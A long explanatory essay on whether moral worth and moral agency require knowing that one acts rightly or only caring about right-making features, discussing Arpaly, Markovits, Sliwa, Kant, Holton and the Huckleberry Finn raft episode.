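# Does moral agency require knowing that one acts rightly, or only caring about what makes acts right?

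## What the question asks

A moral agent is, roughly, a being that can act for moral reasons. Ordinary adults are moral agents and rocks and newborn babies are not, but philosophers disagree about how much moral thinking moral agency requires. Suppose that two passers-by, Ruth and Owen, see a girl go under in a pond, wade in and pull her out together. Ruth wades in thinking "this is the right thing to do". Owen thinks only "she is drowning", and rightness never crosses his mind. Both do the right thing. Philosophers dispute how much credit each of them deserves, and whether a being that could only act in Owen's way, because it had no idea of right and wrong, would be a moral agent.

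Philosophers call this credit *moral worth* and distinguish it from the rightness of the act. A woman who gives to charity purely to cut her tax bill does the right thing but earns no moral credit for it. Ruth and Owen differ from her because what moved each of them had something to do with why the rescue was right. The dispute is about what that connection has to be for an act to have moral worth.

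### Knowing and caring

Ruth knows that her act is right, so she must have the concept of rightness. Rightness is a *moral concept*, as are wrongness and duty. Owen is aware of the facts that make the act right: the girl will die if she stays under, and he is close enough to reach her. Philosophers call such facts *right-making features*. Owen needs concepts such as child, water and drowning to notice them, but these are not moral concepts, even though what they pick out matters a great deal morally. Some writers use "moral concept" more broadly. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, counts concepts that figure in moral reasoning, such as pain and equality, among those a moral agent might need. The narrower usage is more helpful here, because if pain counts as a moral concept, Owen probably has several moral concepts already, and much of the disagreement is hard to see.

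Ruth and Owen may also differ, separately, in what they care about. Owen has what philosophers call *de re* concern for morality (Latin for "about the thing"). He cares about something that in fact matters morally, the girl's life, however he thinks of it. If the thought of rightness moves Ruth, she has *de dicto* concern ("about what is said"), meaning that she cares about doing what is right, thought of as right. Nomy Arpaly, in *Moral Worth*, offers a test to distinguish the two. Diana de Dicto and Deirdre de Rey have always behaved well. A very clever teacher then convinces them both that morality requires some act which they have until now rightly refused to do. Diana starts doing it. Deirdre still refuses and, if pressed, says something like "screw morality, I am not going to do that".

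The same test applies to the pond case. If Ruth and Owen were convinced that morality forbids pulling strangers out of the water, Owen would wade in anyway, while Ruth, if she is like Diana, would stay on the bank. Real people are harder to sort because, as Arpaly grants, most good people care in both ways at once. She also warns against the common mistake of treating *de re* concern as warm feeling and *de dicto* concern as cold resolve. A person can be passionate about doing her duty, and a tired or depressed person can look after a friend for the friend's own sake while feeling very little. Even someone who is asleep can care about morality, in either sense.

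A person can know that an act is right without being motivated by that knowledge. If someone asked Owen afterwards whether he had done the right thing, he would very likely say "of course". He knew it all along, but that wasn't why he went into the water. Someone else might know that an act is right and not care. So the claim that credit requires moral knowledge doesn't imply that this knowledge must motivate the act. And even if the girl's danger is motive enough, Owen may still need to know that he is acting rightly to deserve credit.

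This difference has led to two main views of moral worth. On the *features view*, a right act has moral worth when the agent does it because of the features that make it right, as Owen does. On the *rightness view*, it has moral worth when the agent does it because it is right, as Ruth does. Some versions of the rightness view also require the agent to know that the act is right. Quite a few philosophers want to credit both rescuers and say that either motive is enough.

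### What "moral agent" means

None of this settles who counts as a moral agent, partly because philosophers use the term in several senses. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, finds at least eight notions in a selection of definitions, including having moral obligations, being accountable, deserving praise and blame, and acting competently in moral matters. Haksar, whom she quotes, defines moral agents as "those agents expected to meet the demands of morality", then adds that they are accountable, have duties and are open to praise and blame. Semler objects that someone may have some of these features without the others, and that Haksar does not say whether a moral agent needs them all. Watson, whom she also quotes, requires a moral agent to be able, for the most part, to act "effectively and competently in moral matters". He adds autonomy and accountability, but leaves it unclear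 whether they are part of moral agency itself or only help a person to be competent.

The choice between these definitions matters for a being that is like Owen but has no moral concepts. If it reliably notices when people are in trouble and helps them, it is arguably competent, and so arguably a moral agent by Watson's definition, leaving his additions aside. Haksar's definition is harder for it to meet. One can hope, and even predict, that it will help, but it is less clear that one can *demand* help from a being that has no idea of a demand.

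A definition of moral agency can also settle the question in advance. Nailer (2022), in *Moral Agency*, quotes Tom Regan's definition, on which moral agents can apply impartial moral principles to work out what they ought to do, and can then freely choose to act, or fail to act, as morality "as they conceive it" requires. This excludes anyone without a conception of morality. Nailer thinks Regan reads too much into ordinary moral life, in which people seldom consult impartial principles. He keeps only the structure of the definition, on which moral agents have certain abilities that let them act in certain ways, and acting in those ways makes certain responses to them appropriate. Philosophers can then argue openly about which abilities, ways of acting and responses these are.

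Semler proposes splitting moral agency into two kinds. A *deontic* moral agent ("to do with duty") is a being whose acts can be morally wrong. A *responsible* moral agent is a being that others can hold to account for its wrongs. On her account, every responsible agent is a deontic agent, but not every deontic agent is responsible. Her argument starts from single acts. If somebody coerces Kanav into stealing his coworker's dog, we excuse him but still say that the theft was wrong. She reasons that if a person can do wrong without being responsible for it, there could be beings who are never responsible for the wrongs they do. She suggests that children and, on one account of their condition, psychopaths are likely cases.

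A critic could reply that Kanav's theft counts as wrong only because he is generally a responsible person, whom coercion excuses this once. Semler finds it odd to make a more sophisticated capacity a condition for having a simpler one. That is a fair answer, but it assumes that the capacity to do wrong is the simpler one, which not everyone would grant. *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* treats it as a comparatively uncontroversial conceptual point that whatever is subject to moral standards is also accountable under them. If that is correct, there are no merely deontic agents.

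Semler assigns each type capacities that bear directly on Owen. A deontic agent, the lower type, must be able to act intentionally and must possess moral concepts. A responsible agent must also respond to moral reasons as reasons and have *moral understanding*, a grasp of why acts are right or wrong. A lion that kills a gazelle does nothing wrong, she argues, because wrongness means nothing to the lion, and it would be unfair to hold any being to a standard it lacks the concepts to understand. Her other example is a toddler who shares his toys only so that the other children will play with him. He conforms to a moral norm, but he would stop at once if refusing got him more playtime.

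The toddler example gives us good reason not to count mere conformity as moral action. But the toddler acts from self-interest, which makes him a poor comparison for Owen. A toddler who hands over his toy because the other child is crying would be a closer match, but the example doesn't cover that case.

Nailer also distinguishes two kinds of moral agent, but he sets a different minimum requirement. *Basic* moral agency requires the ability to have desires about other beings' mental states, such as a desire that someone's pain should stop, but not the concept of right. *Flexible* moral agency also requires the ability to represent moral reasons as reasons and guide one's behaviour by them, which lets an agent justify what she does and try to become a better person. A being with Owen's concern and no moral concepts would be a basic moral agent for Nailer but not a moral agent at all for Semler.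 They agree about what goes on in such a being's head but disagree about whether it is enough to make the being's acts moral ones.

### Three requirements that look like one

"A moral agent has to know right from wrong" sounds like a single requirement. It can mean at least three things:

- (a) that the agent knows, of this particular act, that it is right;
- (b) that she has a general capacity to judge right and wrong;
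- (c) that she possesses moral concepts at all.

A person can lack moral knowledge about a particular act and still have the general capacity for such knowledge. Arpaly describes a man called Ted, who drinks, gambles and cheerfully admits that he may not be "a moral guy". He cares that people are not miserable and that his friends are happy. When his friend Clarissa is in crisis, he sees correctly that having a drink with him would help her relax and talk about it. He buys the drinks, although he believes that drinking alcohol is immoral. Ted does the right thing while believing it wrong, so he doesn't know that it is right. (The famous case of this type is Huckleberry Finn, who helps a man escape from slavery against his own moral convictions.) But Ted does make moral judgements, and he agrees, for example, that murder is wrong.

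Ted also makes many bad moral judgments, and one might wonder whether he is talking about morality at all. Arpaly replies that Kant thought it wrong to sell one's hair, and nobody concludes that Kant was talking about something other than morality. A reader who thinks the capacity to judge means the capacity to judge *well* can replace Ted with someone whose moral views are sound except for one mistaken scruple about alcohol.

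Someone can have moral concepts but lack the capacity to judge. Semler borrows from Michael McKenna the example of Lennie, the farmhand in Steinbeck's *Of Mice and Men*, who has a serious cognitive impairment and who kills animals, and eventually a woman, without meaning to. Lennie knows, to some extent, that he has done something wrong, so he has at least a rudimentary concept of wrongness, but he cannot use it to work out what he ought to do in a new situation. In the novel, Lennie's sense of having done a bad thing is hard to separate from his fear that his companion George will be angry, so someone could doubt that he has a *moral* concept. An older child who has learned that lying and hitting are wrong, but cannot work out what to do when two rules conflict, would serve equally well as an example.

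Possessing moral concepts is the weakest of the three requirements, because knowing that a particular act is right and having a general capacity to judge both require the concept of right. However, someone can know that one act is right without having the general capacity. If a child can learn that giving a toy back is right simply by taking her mother's word for it, then she knows something about this act but may have no idea what to say about the next one.

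These requirements are easy to confuse. If Ted deserves credit for the drink, then credit does not require knowing that one's act is right. But credit might still require moral concepts, because Ted has them, and a being that lacked the concept of wrong could not even make his mistake. Conversely, showing that a moral agent must have moral concepts does not show that she must apply them every time she acts, let alone apply them correctly.

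### From credit to agency

Most of the philosophical work on Ruth and Owen concerns moral worth. To get from there to a conclusion about moral agency takes a further step: if an act can earn credit without some capacity, then acting as a moral agent does not require that capacity. Nailer makes the step explicit. Theories of moral responsibility lay down conditions under which people deserve praise or blame, and he recasts each condition as an ability, so that moral agents turn out to be the individuals who are able to meet the conditions. Spelled out for moral concepts, the argument runs like this:

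1. Only a moral agent can earn moral credit.
2. A being without moral concepts can earn moral credit.
3. So a being without moral concepts can be a moral agent.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but a theory of moral worth may not supply the second premise. Such theories nearly always start from someone who is already an agent, usually an adult with normal capacities, and ask what credit that person deserves for one act. Semler notes that Arpaly, whose account Nailer builds on, never defines moral agency and is interested in why the same act can earn different people different amounts of praise. If Owen deserves full credit, then a person can earn credit for an act in which his moral concepts played no part. This doesn't settle whether he could have earned it without having any moral concepts. Similarly, a good driver may brake for a cyclist without thinking of the highway code,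 but we still license only people who have learned it.

A defender of the step can ask what a capacity contributes if the agent earns his credit without using it. One possible answer is that the capacity is a safeguard. If Owen could have reached the girl only by pushing another child into the water, he would have stopped to think, and perhaps we credit him partly because he is someone who would. Anyone who gives this answer then has to show that stopping to think would require moral concepts, and not just concern for the other child.

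Arpaly does not draw Nailer's conclusion from her theory. Delon (2024), in *Letting Animals Off the Hook*, quotes her view that a dog may act for reasons to some extent but cannot respond to moral ones, since its mind presumably cannot grasp respect for persons or even friendship. She told Nailer in 2019 that children become moral agents at around the age when they correctly use the phrase "it's not fair". So she thinks earning credit has background conditions that a theory of credit need not mention. Her reason for excluding the dog, though, is that it cannot grasp what makes acts right, which is different from lacking the concept of rightness.

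The first premise is also open to doubt. Mark Rowlands holds that a creature can have morally good motives without being responsible for what it does, and he calls such creatures moral subjects rather than moral agents. If admiring them for their motives is a way of giving them credit, then credit does not imply agency.

Even if the argument succeeds, it may not establish full moral agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* notes that Dana Nelkin and Susan Wolf have questioned the common assumption among philosophers that deserving praise and deserving blame require the same capacities. Delon describes one version of the asymmetry, on which a person deserves blame only if she could have done otherwise, but acting for the right reasons is enough to deserve praise. A being might then deserve praise for rescuing someone but never blame for failing to. On a definition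 like Haksar's, which mentions praise and blame together, it is hard to say whether that being is a full moral agent or only a partial one.

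## Doing right because of the features that make an act right

On the features view, it is enough for moral credit that Owen went into the pond because a girl was drowning. Arpaly published the best-known statement of the view in 2002 and reworded it slightly in her 2003 book *Unprincipled Virtue*. It has two clauses. Under the *right reasons clause*, a person deserves praise for doing the right thing if she does it for the reasons that make it right. Under the *concern clause*, she deserves more praise, other things being equal, the stronger the moral concern that led her to do it. This concern is *de re*, the kind Owen has.

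In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Markovits (2010) defends a similar account. Someone's *motivating* reasons are the considerations that move her to act, and the *justifying* reasons are the considerations that make the act the one she ought to do. For Markovits, an act has moral worth if and only if these reasons coincide. Owen goes in because the girl will drown, which is also why he ought to go in, so his act has moral worth. If a third passer-by had jumped in because a newspaper photographer was watching, his reasons would not have coincided, and his act would have had no moral worth.

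"If and only if" combines two claims, which Toppinen (2018) separates in *From duty for the right reasons*. The *sufficiency* claim is that acting for the right-making reasons is enough for moral worth, so Owen gets credit. The *necessity* claim is that an act has moral worth only if it is done for those reasons. Ruth went in because it was right, and the rightness of the rescue isn't one of the facts that make it right. If nothing else moved her, the necessity claim implies that she gets no credit. Toppinen reads Arpaly and Markovits as accepting both claims. Someone who wants to credit both rescuers can keep the sufficiency claim and drop the necessity claim. Only the sufficiency claim matters for whether a being without moral concepts could earn credit.

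Neither account includes a theory of which features make acts right. Arpaly admits that a full theory of moral worth has to wait until we have one. Markovits argues for her account without assuming any particular moral theory, but she finds that it has implausible results when combined with utilitarianism. Suppose the rescue is right because it produces more happiness overall than anything else Owen could do. Owen was thinking about the girl, not about overall happiness, so his reason and the justifying reason don't coincide and he gets no credit, which is hard to believe. Markovits counts the implausible results against utilitarianism, though a committed utilitarian could count them against her account of moral worth.

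### The grocer and the extremist

Kant's grocer charges everyone a fair price because a reputation for honesty is good for business. He does the right thing but earns no credit, and a natural explanation is that he does right only by accident. For Arpaly, it is an accident because his motive has nothing to do with what makes fair prices right. The explanation can't just be that the profit motive is unreliable, since cheating may be profitable next week. She imagines a world in which an invisible hand ensures that the pursuit of profit always leads to right action, and the grocer there still seems to deserve no credit. She compares him to someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal, which isn't what makes it good, and so happens to read a very good novel.

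One might object that in this world it is the invisible hand that is reliable, and that the grocer would cheat as soon as it stopped working. That is true, but it seems to help Arpaly, because it suggests that what we want to know about the grocer is what he is responding to. (Critics have since argued that an agent like Owen also does right by accident.)

The grocer cares neither about rightness nor about his customers, so his case doesn't help us choose between Ruth and Owen. Arpaly offers a more useful case, about a man she calls Ron. She uses it against Barbara Herman, a Kantian, who holds that a morally worthy act comes, at the very least, from the agent's interest in acting rightly. Ron is an extremist who believes that killing people is not generally wrong but that killing a fellow Jew is. He would very much like to kill Tamara, who is Jewish, but he refrains because he wants to do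 the right thing, and he is correct that sparing her is right. Yet he deserves no praise, because Tamara's being Jewish is not what makes it wrong to kill her. Arpaly concludes that wanting to do right is not sufficient for credit.

Herman's "at the very least" leaves room for a further condition, and knowledge is the natural one to add. Ron's belief that he ought to spare Tamara is true, but he infers it from a false principle, so he hardly knows it. Arpaly is willing to suppose that wanting to do right would be sufficient if the agent also had moral knowledge. Ron's case therefore doesn't count against the view that credit requires both the desire to do right and moral knowledge. To answer that view, Arpaly needs a case in which someone earns credit with neither.

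### Huckleberry Finn

In chapter 16 of Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck, a white boy running away from an abusive father, is drifting down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. As they approach the town where Jim expects to be free, Huck's conscience troubles him. The law counts Jim as the property of Miss Watson, who has never harmed Huck, and Huck thinks he is helping to rob her. When Jim says he will also get his wife and children out of slavery, by theft if necessary, Huck decides to report him and immediately feels "light as a feather". As Huck sets off in the canoe, Jim calls out that Huck is the only friend he has. Then two men hunting for runaways ask Huck whether the man on the raft is black or white. He tries to tell them the truth, but can't get the words out. He says "He's white" and keeps them off the raft with a story about his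 father having smallpox. Afterwards he feels bad, "because I knowed very well I had done wrong".

*Akrasia* is acting against one's own judgement of what is best. The usual examples are of people doing something bad, such as having a drink they had decided against. In a 1999 paper with Timothy Schroeder, Arpaly discussed the opposite case, *inverse akrasia*, in which an agent acts against a mistaken judgement and so does the right thing. This isn't always to the agent's credit, since a man who has resolved to do something dreadful may simply lose his nerve. So Arpaly also has to show that Huck, who does right while believing it wrong, does it for the right reasons.

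On Arpaly's reading, Huck takes in evidence throughout the journey that Jim is a person like himself. They share a language and much of the same knowledge, ignorance and superstition. Huck never thinks this through, and his official opinions don't change, but he treats Jim more and more as a friend. When he has the chance to hand Jim over, he is reluctant largely because he has come to see Jim as a person, and Jim's being a person is what makes it wrong to hand him over. So Huck acts for the right reason without knowing that it is the right reason. Arpaly stresses that he doesn't believe, even in the back of his mind, that he is doing right. He is the opposite of the liberal who crosses the road when someone of another race approaches. If Huck deserves praise, then a person can deserve praise without wanting to do right or knowing that they are doing it.

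She thinks such people are common. Her everyday example is a student who preaches selfishness with a copy of *Atlas Shrugged* in hand, but loses sleep helping his classmates. We usually think of him as a good person who is very bad at abstract thought, not as a bad person who keeps doing good by luck.

Arpaly still thinks moral knowledge is important. Huck would be a better person if his convictions were less appalling. Someone who takes his virtues for vices is likely to try to get rid of them, and some right acts, such as voting for the right candidate, are very hard for someone who can't think well about moral questions. So a person has good reason to want moral knowledge even if she can earn credit for a particular act without it.

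### Goebbels and the depth of concern

Even Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, could satisfy the right reasons clause. He suffered from what he called attacks of "weakness of will", in which he felt compassion for the regime's victims. He blamed fatigue and stress and got over the attacks fairly easily. Arpaly imagines that at the end of a long day he gives in to one and lets a Jewish acquaintance leave Germany, at little risk to himself. She stipulates that he acts for the same reasons as Huck. Like Huck, he then does the right thing for the right reasons and against his own judgement, but hardly anyone would admire him for it.

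Arpaly uses the concern clause to explain the difference. Huck doesn't have to be tired or drunk to help Jim, and his concern for Jim overcomes convictions that everyone around him shares. Goebbels can normally brush his compassion aside, his racism goes much deeper, and he gives way on this one evening mostly because he is tired. Stress can partly excuse someone for a bad act, and she suggests that here it "excuses" Goebbels from praise for a good one. She concedes that Huck might help Jim only because he has very little self-control, but she assumes that his concern is strong enough to overcome a normal amount of it.

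On Arpaly's account, an agent can care deeply about something without approving of it, and Huck doesn't approve of what he cares about. She illustrates differences in depth with three people who help others. One keeps helping through a severe depression. Another helps as long as she has no serious troubles of her own. The third gives money because a charity happens to ring on a Sunday morning when her credit card is within reach. Kant would say that the depressed woman acts from duty and the untroubled one from a different motive, inclination. Arpaly thinks that all three act for moral reasons but differ in how much they care, as two people may both go to the gym for their health although one cares about it more.

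We can't measure a person's concern just by how easily something could have stopped her, as a case that Toppinen traces to Markovits shows. A dog-lover risks his life to save a drowning stranger. If his dog had been there, he would have refused to leave it, or been too distracted to notice the stranger. Most people would still credit him with the rescue. Arpaly can agree, because a man who risks his life for a stranger cares a great deal about strangers, even if he cares more about his dog. By contrast, almost anything can override Goebbels's compassion.

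### What moved Huck

Arpaly's argument from Huck depends on his motive, which Twain's text leaves open to dispute. Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, saw the episode as a contest in which sympathy defeats a bad morality. By sympathy he means any fellow-feeling, and he insists that it is a feeling and not a judgement about what one ought to do. A mother whose sick child clings to her and screams at the doctor may long to keep him while judging that she ought to hand him over. Bennett's evidence is that the arguments Huck considers are all on the side of his conscience: Miss Watson has done nothing to deserve losing Jim, and Huck could have paddled ashore and told somebody. When Jim calls Huck his only friend, Huck doesn't consider what friends owe each other. Jim's words just "take the tuck all out of me", and a moment later Huck "just felt sick".

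Bennett is right that Huck never gives himself a reason for helping Jim, but people often act for reasons they don't put into words, so Huck may still have had one. Arpaly cites his behaviour in the novel's previous chapter, where he finds himself apologising to Jim, which was unthinkable in a society that treated black men as subhuman. She agrees that Huck would deserve no praise if his reluctance to turn Jim in came from some primitive mechanism, like the one that makes people favour animals with big eyes, because then he wouldn't be acting for a reason.

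However, sympathy can involve noticing morally relevant facts. To feel for Jim because he is about to lose his freedom, Huck has to notice that he is about to lose it, and this is surely one of the things that make it wrong to betray him. So even if sympathy alone moved Huck, he might still satisfy the right reasons clause, depending on whether his sympathy responded to Jim's situation. Suppose the two men had come to tell Jim that he was legally free. If Huck would have been just as unable to say who was on the raft, then his reluctance had little to do with Jim's freedom. If he would have told them gladly, then he was responding to something that matters morally. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) comes close to this position. It argues that many of our everyday moral responses to people don't depend on moral beliefs about them, and that Huck's response to Jim shapes his sense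 of Jim's humanity, whereas Arpaly thinks that his sense of Jim's humanity shapes his response.

Clarke (2020) points out in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience* that the last part of the novel causes trouble for both Bennett and Arpaly. Jim is held in a cabin on a plantation. Huck and Tom Sawyer could easily get him out, but Tom spends three weeks making the escape more like an adventure novel, and Huck goes along with it. They hide a piece of brass candlestick in Jim's food, which wrecks his teeth, and they fill the cabin with rats, snakes and spiders. Huck is delighted with how well the candlestick works. Clarke finds it hard to believe that a good-natured boy would do this to a friend whom he had recognised, even unconsciously, as his moral equal. Huck also never doubts that slavery is acceptable, and he shows no particular concern for the other slaves he meets. When Jim gives up his chance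 of escape to stay with Tom, who has been shot, Huck explains this by deciding that Jim is "white inside". Even in chapter 16, Huck feels sorry for the stranger who owns Jim's children and not for the children.

Clarke suggests that by chapter 16 Huck has unconsciously concluded only that Jim deserves somewhat better treatment than slaves usually got. This explains the lie to the slave hunters as well as Arpaly's reading does, and it fits the later chapters better. He argues that a Huck who saw no more than this would earn no praise by her standard, because he wouldn't be responding to what makes the act right. That seems too strict. If the slave hunters had caught Jim, he would probably have ended up at harsher work down the river, far from his wife and children, and this is part of what made it wrong to betray him. Arpaly and Schroeder say, in a later statement of the view that Toppinen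 quotes, that an act earns praise to the extent that it manifests a desire for the "complete or partial right or good (correctly conceptualized)". A Huck who had grasped only part of the case for helping Jim could then earn partial credit. He would be less admirable than the Huck Arpaly describes, but more admirable than the grocer. Clarke doesn't deny that some inversely akratic acts are praiseworthy.

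Portmore, in *Moral Worth Requires a Fundamental Concern for What Ultimately Matters*, doubts that knowing Huck's motive would settle whether he deserves credit. Let's grant that Huck helps Jim because Jim is a fellow human being who would lose his freedom. If Huck would have helped even had he known that Jim planned to kill several white children in revenge, then it was luck that his motive led him to do right, and Portmore would deny him credit. He thinks an agent must care properly about everyone the act might affect. He also points out that "the reasons that make it right" could mean either features of the act or the people and things that ultimately matter, and he isn't sure which Arpaly and Markovits intend. If they mean the latter, they may already agree with him.

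James Montmarquet has a different argument against praising Huck, which *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* presents and rejects. He argues that Huck would have deserved praise for believing he ought to help Jim, but Huck didn't believe this. Huck may not be to blame for lacking that belief or failing to act on it, but that makes him blameless, not praiseworthy. Huck offers a similar excuse for what he takes to be his own wickedness, saying that someone who doesn't "get started right when he's little" has no chance. The excuse is weaker than it looks because, as Clarke shows, Huck had heard of abolitionism. When he first promises to keep Jim's secret, he expects people to call him a "low down Ablitionist." Montmarquet's argument will not persuade anyone who accepts the features view, since on that view Huck can earn praise without acting on a moral belief.

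### Whether Huck thought he was doing wrong

Bennett and Arpaly both assume that Huck believes he is doing wrong when he lies to the slave hunters. Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, thinks that Twain saw it differently. People with blindsight respond to things they aren't aware of seeing. By analogy, Holton uses *moral blindsight* for acting on a moral reason without being aware of doing so, which is what Arpaly attributes to Huck. Holton's main evidence against this reading dates from about ten years after the novel, when Twain toured the world reading the episode aloud. In his notes for an introduction, Twain described a collision between "a sound heart & a deformed conscience". He also added lines to the text. After Jim calls to him from the raft, Huck now says that he "couldn't seem to tell whether I was doing right or doing wrong", and a little later, "I just let go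 and give up." Holton concludes that by the time Huck lies to the men, he is confused and has no judgement left to act against, so he isn't akratic.

In the novel, though, Huck says that he "knowed very well" he had done wrong. Holton suggests that by "wrong" Huck means only what his conscience calls wrong. In the same passage Huck thinks that he would have felt just as bad if he had given Jim up, and in a version that Twain wrote in 1896, Huck tells his conscience that it doesn't know right from wrong. Holton argues that if Huck's conscience would also have tormented him for betraying Jim, it must have had a second moral code to judge him by. That code would have to come from his heart, so his wish to protect Jim must have seemed in some way moral to Huck himself.

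Huck's remark is decent evidence for this, although anyone who has just betrayed a friend may feel wretched without having a second moral code. The added lines are weaker evidence because Twain wrote them long after the novel, and in the same reading copy Huck says, when he decides to turn Jim in, that he "knowed I was doing right now". In the original text, when Huck starts to waver, he says only that he wasn't certain whether he was glad he had set out.

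Arpaly and Markovits both say that nothing important depends on what Twain meant. They need only a psychologically possible person who acts rightly, for the right reasons, while believing that he acts wrongly. Holton replies that we admire Huck after reading many pages about the boy Twain described, and we can't change the boy and assume that our admiration will stay the same. He also rejects two of Arpaly and Schroeder's other examples. Neoptolemus, the young warrior in Sophocles' *Philoctetes* who tricks a man out of his bow and then gives it back, knows that the trick was dishonourable. According to Thomas Keneally's book about him, Oskar Schindler always saw his rescues of Jewish workers as morally required.

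Holton expects moral blindsight to be rare, though he doesn't claim it is impossible. His first reason is that people like to think well of themselves, so someone with a good motive will usually notice it. He also thinks that sympathy tends to bring moral beliefs with it, roughly as seeing a thing makes us believe it is there. Bennett had offered Heinrich Himmler as a real person who kept his sympathies apart from his moral principles, since Himmler praised his men for remaining "decent" while they carried out mass murder. Holton points out that Himmler restricted decency to people of "our own blood" in the same speech, and finds no evidence that Himmler felt any sympathy for his victims.

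If Holton is right, Arpaly loses her most famous example of someone who does right while convinced that it is wrong. But the example still supports most of what she used it to show. On Holton's reading, Huck can't tell whether he is doing right or wrong, so he doesn't know that he is doing right, and Holton agrees that we think well of him for lying to the slave hunters. Anyone who says that credit requires knowledge still has to explain why we think well of Huck.

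### What the case establishes

Like the case of Ted and the drinks, Huck's case bears on requirement (a), knowing that this particular act is right, but not on requirement (c), having moral concepts at all. Huck couldn't torment himself on the raft without the concepts of right, wrong and stealing. He also has some general capacity to judge, requirement (b), since he strongly disapproves, for instance, of slave sales that split up families.

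Holton's warning about rewriting Huck also applies if we take away Huck's moral concepts and credit what is left, even though those concepts did nothing to help Jim and, if anything, nearly got him caught. On Holton's reading, Huck's wish to protect Jim already seems moral to Huck, which it couldn't if he had no idea of morality. Even on Arpaly's reading, part of what impresses us is that Huck's concern for Jim was strong enough to defeat his conscience, and a boy with no moral concepts would have had no conscience to defeat. He might have cared about Jim just as deeply, but we would need other evidence of it, such as his lying for Jim even when the lie put his own life at risk.

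## Doing right because one knows it is right

Ruth waded into the pond because it was the right thing to do. Kant gives the classic defence of her motive in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*. He holds that a morally good act must be done for the sake of the moral law as well as conform to it, because other motives produce lawful acts only some of the time. Someone who does what duty requires because duty requires it acts from what philosophers call the *motive of duty*. In Kant's best-known illustration, a man who loves making other people happy helps them whenever he can. Kant finds him likeable but gives his acts no moral worth. Later, the man's own sorrows deaden his sympathy, but he makes himself help somebody simply because he ought to. For Kant, this is his first act with genuine moral worth.

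Many readers find this harsh, since it seems to penalise the man for enjoying himself. Herman (1981), in *On the Value of Acting From the Motive of Duty*, explains what his earlier acts lacked without objecting to his enjoyment. Suppose a very sympathetic person sees someone struggling late at night with a heavy load at the back door of an art museum, and goes to help. The stranger is stealing a painting. Sympathy makes the helper want to relieve the struggle, whether or not doing so is right. Herman therefore thinks credit requires an interest in acting rightly.

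The example doesn't separate the two motives well. If the helper doesn't know about the theft, a person with a strong sense of duty might help too, since helping with a heavy load is usually right. Herman needs a helper who notices the theft and keeps helping because the man's back hurts. Such a person does seem to lack something, but it could be concern for the painting's owner.

Herman also has to account for people with several motives at once, as Ruth would be if she were fond of the girl as well as dutiful. *Kant on duty in the groundwork* compares three views of such cases. Richard Henson thought that an act has moral worth if the agent's sense of duty would have been enough to produce it. Herman thinks duty has to be the primary motive, the one on which Ruth actually acts. Noa Latham doubts that a person can have two motives and act on only one of them, and concludes that for Kant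 only acts done from duty alone have moral worth. On Latham's reading, affectionate parents' care for their children would hardly ever have moral worth. Kant may have thought so, but a modern defender of Ruth has good reason to prefer one of the other two views.

### The Rightness Condition

An interest in doing right can go badly wrong. Ron the extremist had it when he spared Tamara because she was Jewish, and he deserved no praise. Sliwa (2016), in *Moral Worth and Moral Knowledge*, adds the requirement that Ron fails to meet. According to her *Rightness Condition*, a right act has moral worth if and only if both of the following motivate it:

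- the agent's concern for doing what is right (the *conative* requirement, meaning that it has to do with wanting);
- her knowledge that the act is the right thing to do (the *knowledge* requirement).

Sliwa holds that the knowledge and the concern are each necessary and are together sufficient. Ruth has both, provided that she knows she is acting rightly and doesn't merely suppose so. Kant's grocer may have the knowledge without the concern, since he can know that fair prices are right and still charge them only because it is good for business. Owen gets no credit either, because even if he knew he was doing right, that knowledge was no part of why he went into the water.

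Sliwa asks for knowledge because she thinks that a creditworthy act can't be right by a fluke, and that only knowledge rules flukes out. (Zoe Johnson King, who shares the worry about accidents, asks only that the agent believe her act to be right.)

Huckleberry Finn doesn't know that he is doing right when he lies to the slave hunters. Sliwa still agrees with Arpaly that Huck is a good boy. She distinguishes the goodness of a person's character from the moral worth of a particular act, and holds that we admire Huck for his character. On her view, his lie can lack moral worth without making him any less admirable.

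Nathan Howard objects in *One Desire Too Many* that character and action are not so independent. People's actions normally come from their character, and Huck protects Jim because of the qualities that make him a good boy. It does seem odd to admire Huck's good heart but give him no credit when following it requires his greatest sacrifice. Sliwa could still point out that a person often does several things at once and can deserve credit for some and not others. She might say that Huck knew it was right to stand by a friend, although he didn't know it was right to help Jim escape. But this doesn't fit the novel well, because Huck never considers what friends owe each other.

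### The argument from advice

Advice is awkward for the features view, as Huck's case is for Sliwa. In her doctoral dissertation, *Praise without perfection* (2012), Sliwa argues that what other people tell us is an important source of moral knowledge, and sometimes the only one we have. She turned this into a dilemma for the features view in a later article of the same title.

Suppose that Priya has promised her father not to tell her brother how ill he is, and now her brother asks. She can't work out whether to keep the promise, so she consults her aunt, whose moral advice has always been good. The aunt says "tell him", and Priya does. Let's suppose this is right because her brother would otherwise lose his last chance to make peace with their father. Priya knows nothing of their quarrel. The argument then runs:

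1. Someone like Priya, who seeks out good moral advice and follows it, can deserve credit for the act she was advised to do.
2. On a strict version of the features view, she earns credit only if the facts that make the act right motivate her. The quarrel makes it right to tell her brother, and the aunt's advice doesn't, so Priya gets no credit.
3. On a looser version, her aunt's advice counts as a right-making reason too, perhaps because it is good evidence that the act is right. Priya then gets credit, but so do some bad people who do wrong on the advice of somebody they trust.
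4. So the strict version gives too little credit and the looser version gives too much.

To see why the third premise is plausible, imagine a young man in a violent sect whose teacher has told him that he ought to beat a woman for leaving it. If advice from a trusted person is the kind of thing that makes acts right, he seems to have a right-making reason for the beating. One could reply that the beating is still wrong, and that only right acts have moral worth. But suppose the teacher instead tells him, for a horrible reason, to leave the woman alone. He obeys and does the right thing for the same kind of reason as Priya, but he does not seem to deserve more credit than Ron.

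The Rightness Condition accounts for these cases. Priya wants to do right, and if her aunt knows what is right, Priya can learn it from her. The young man can't get that knowledge from his teacher, who doesn't have it, even when the teacher happens to be correct.

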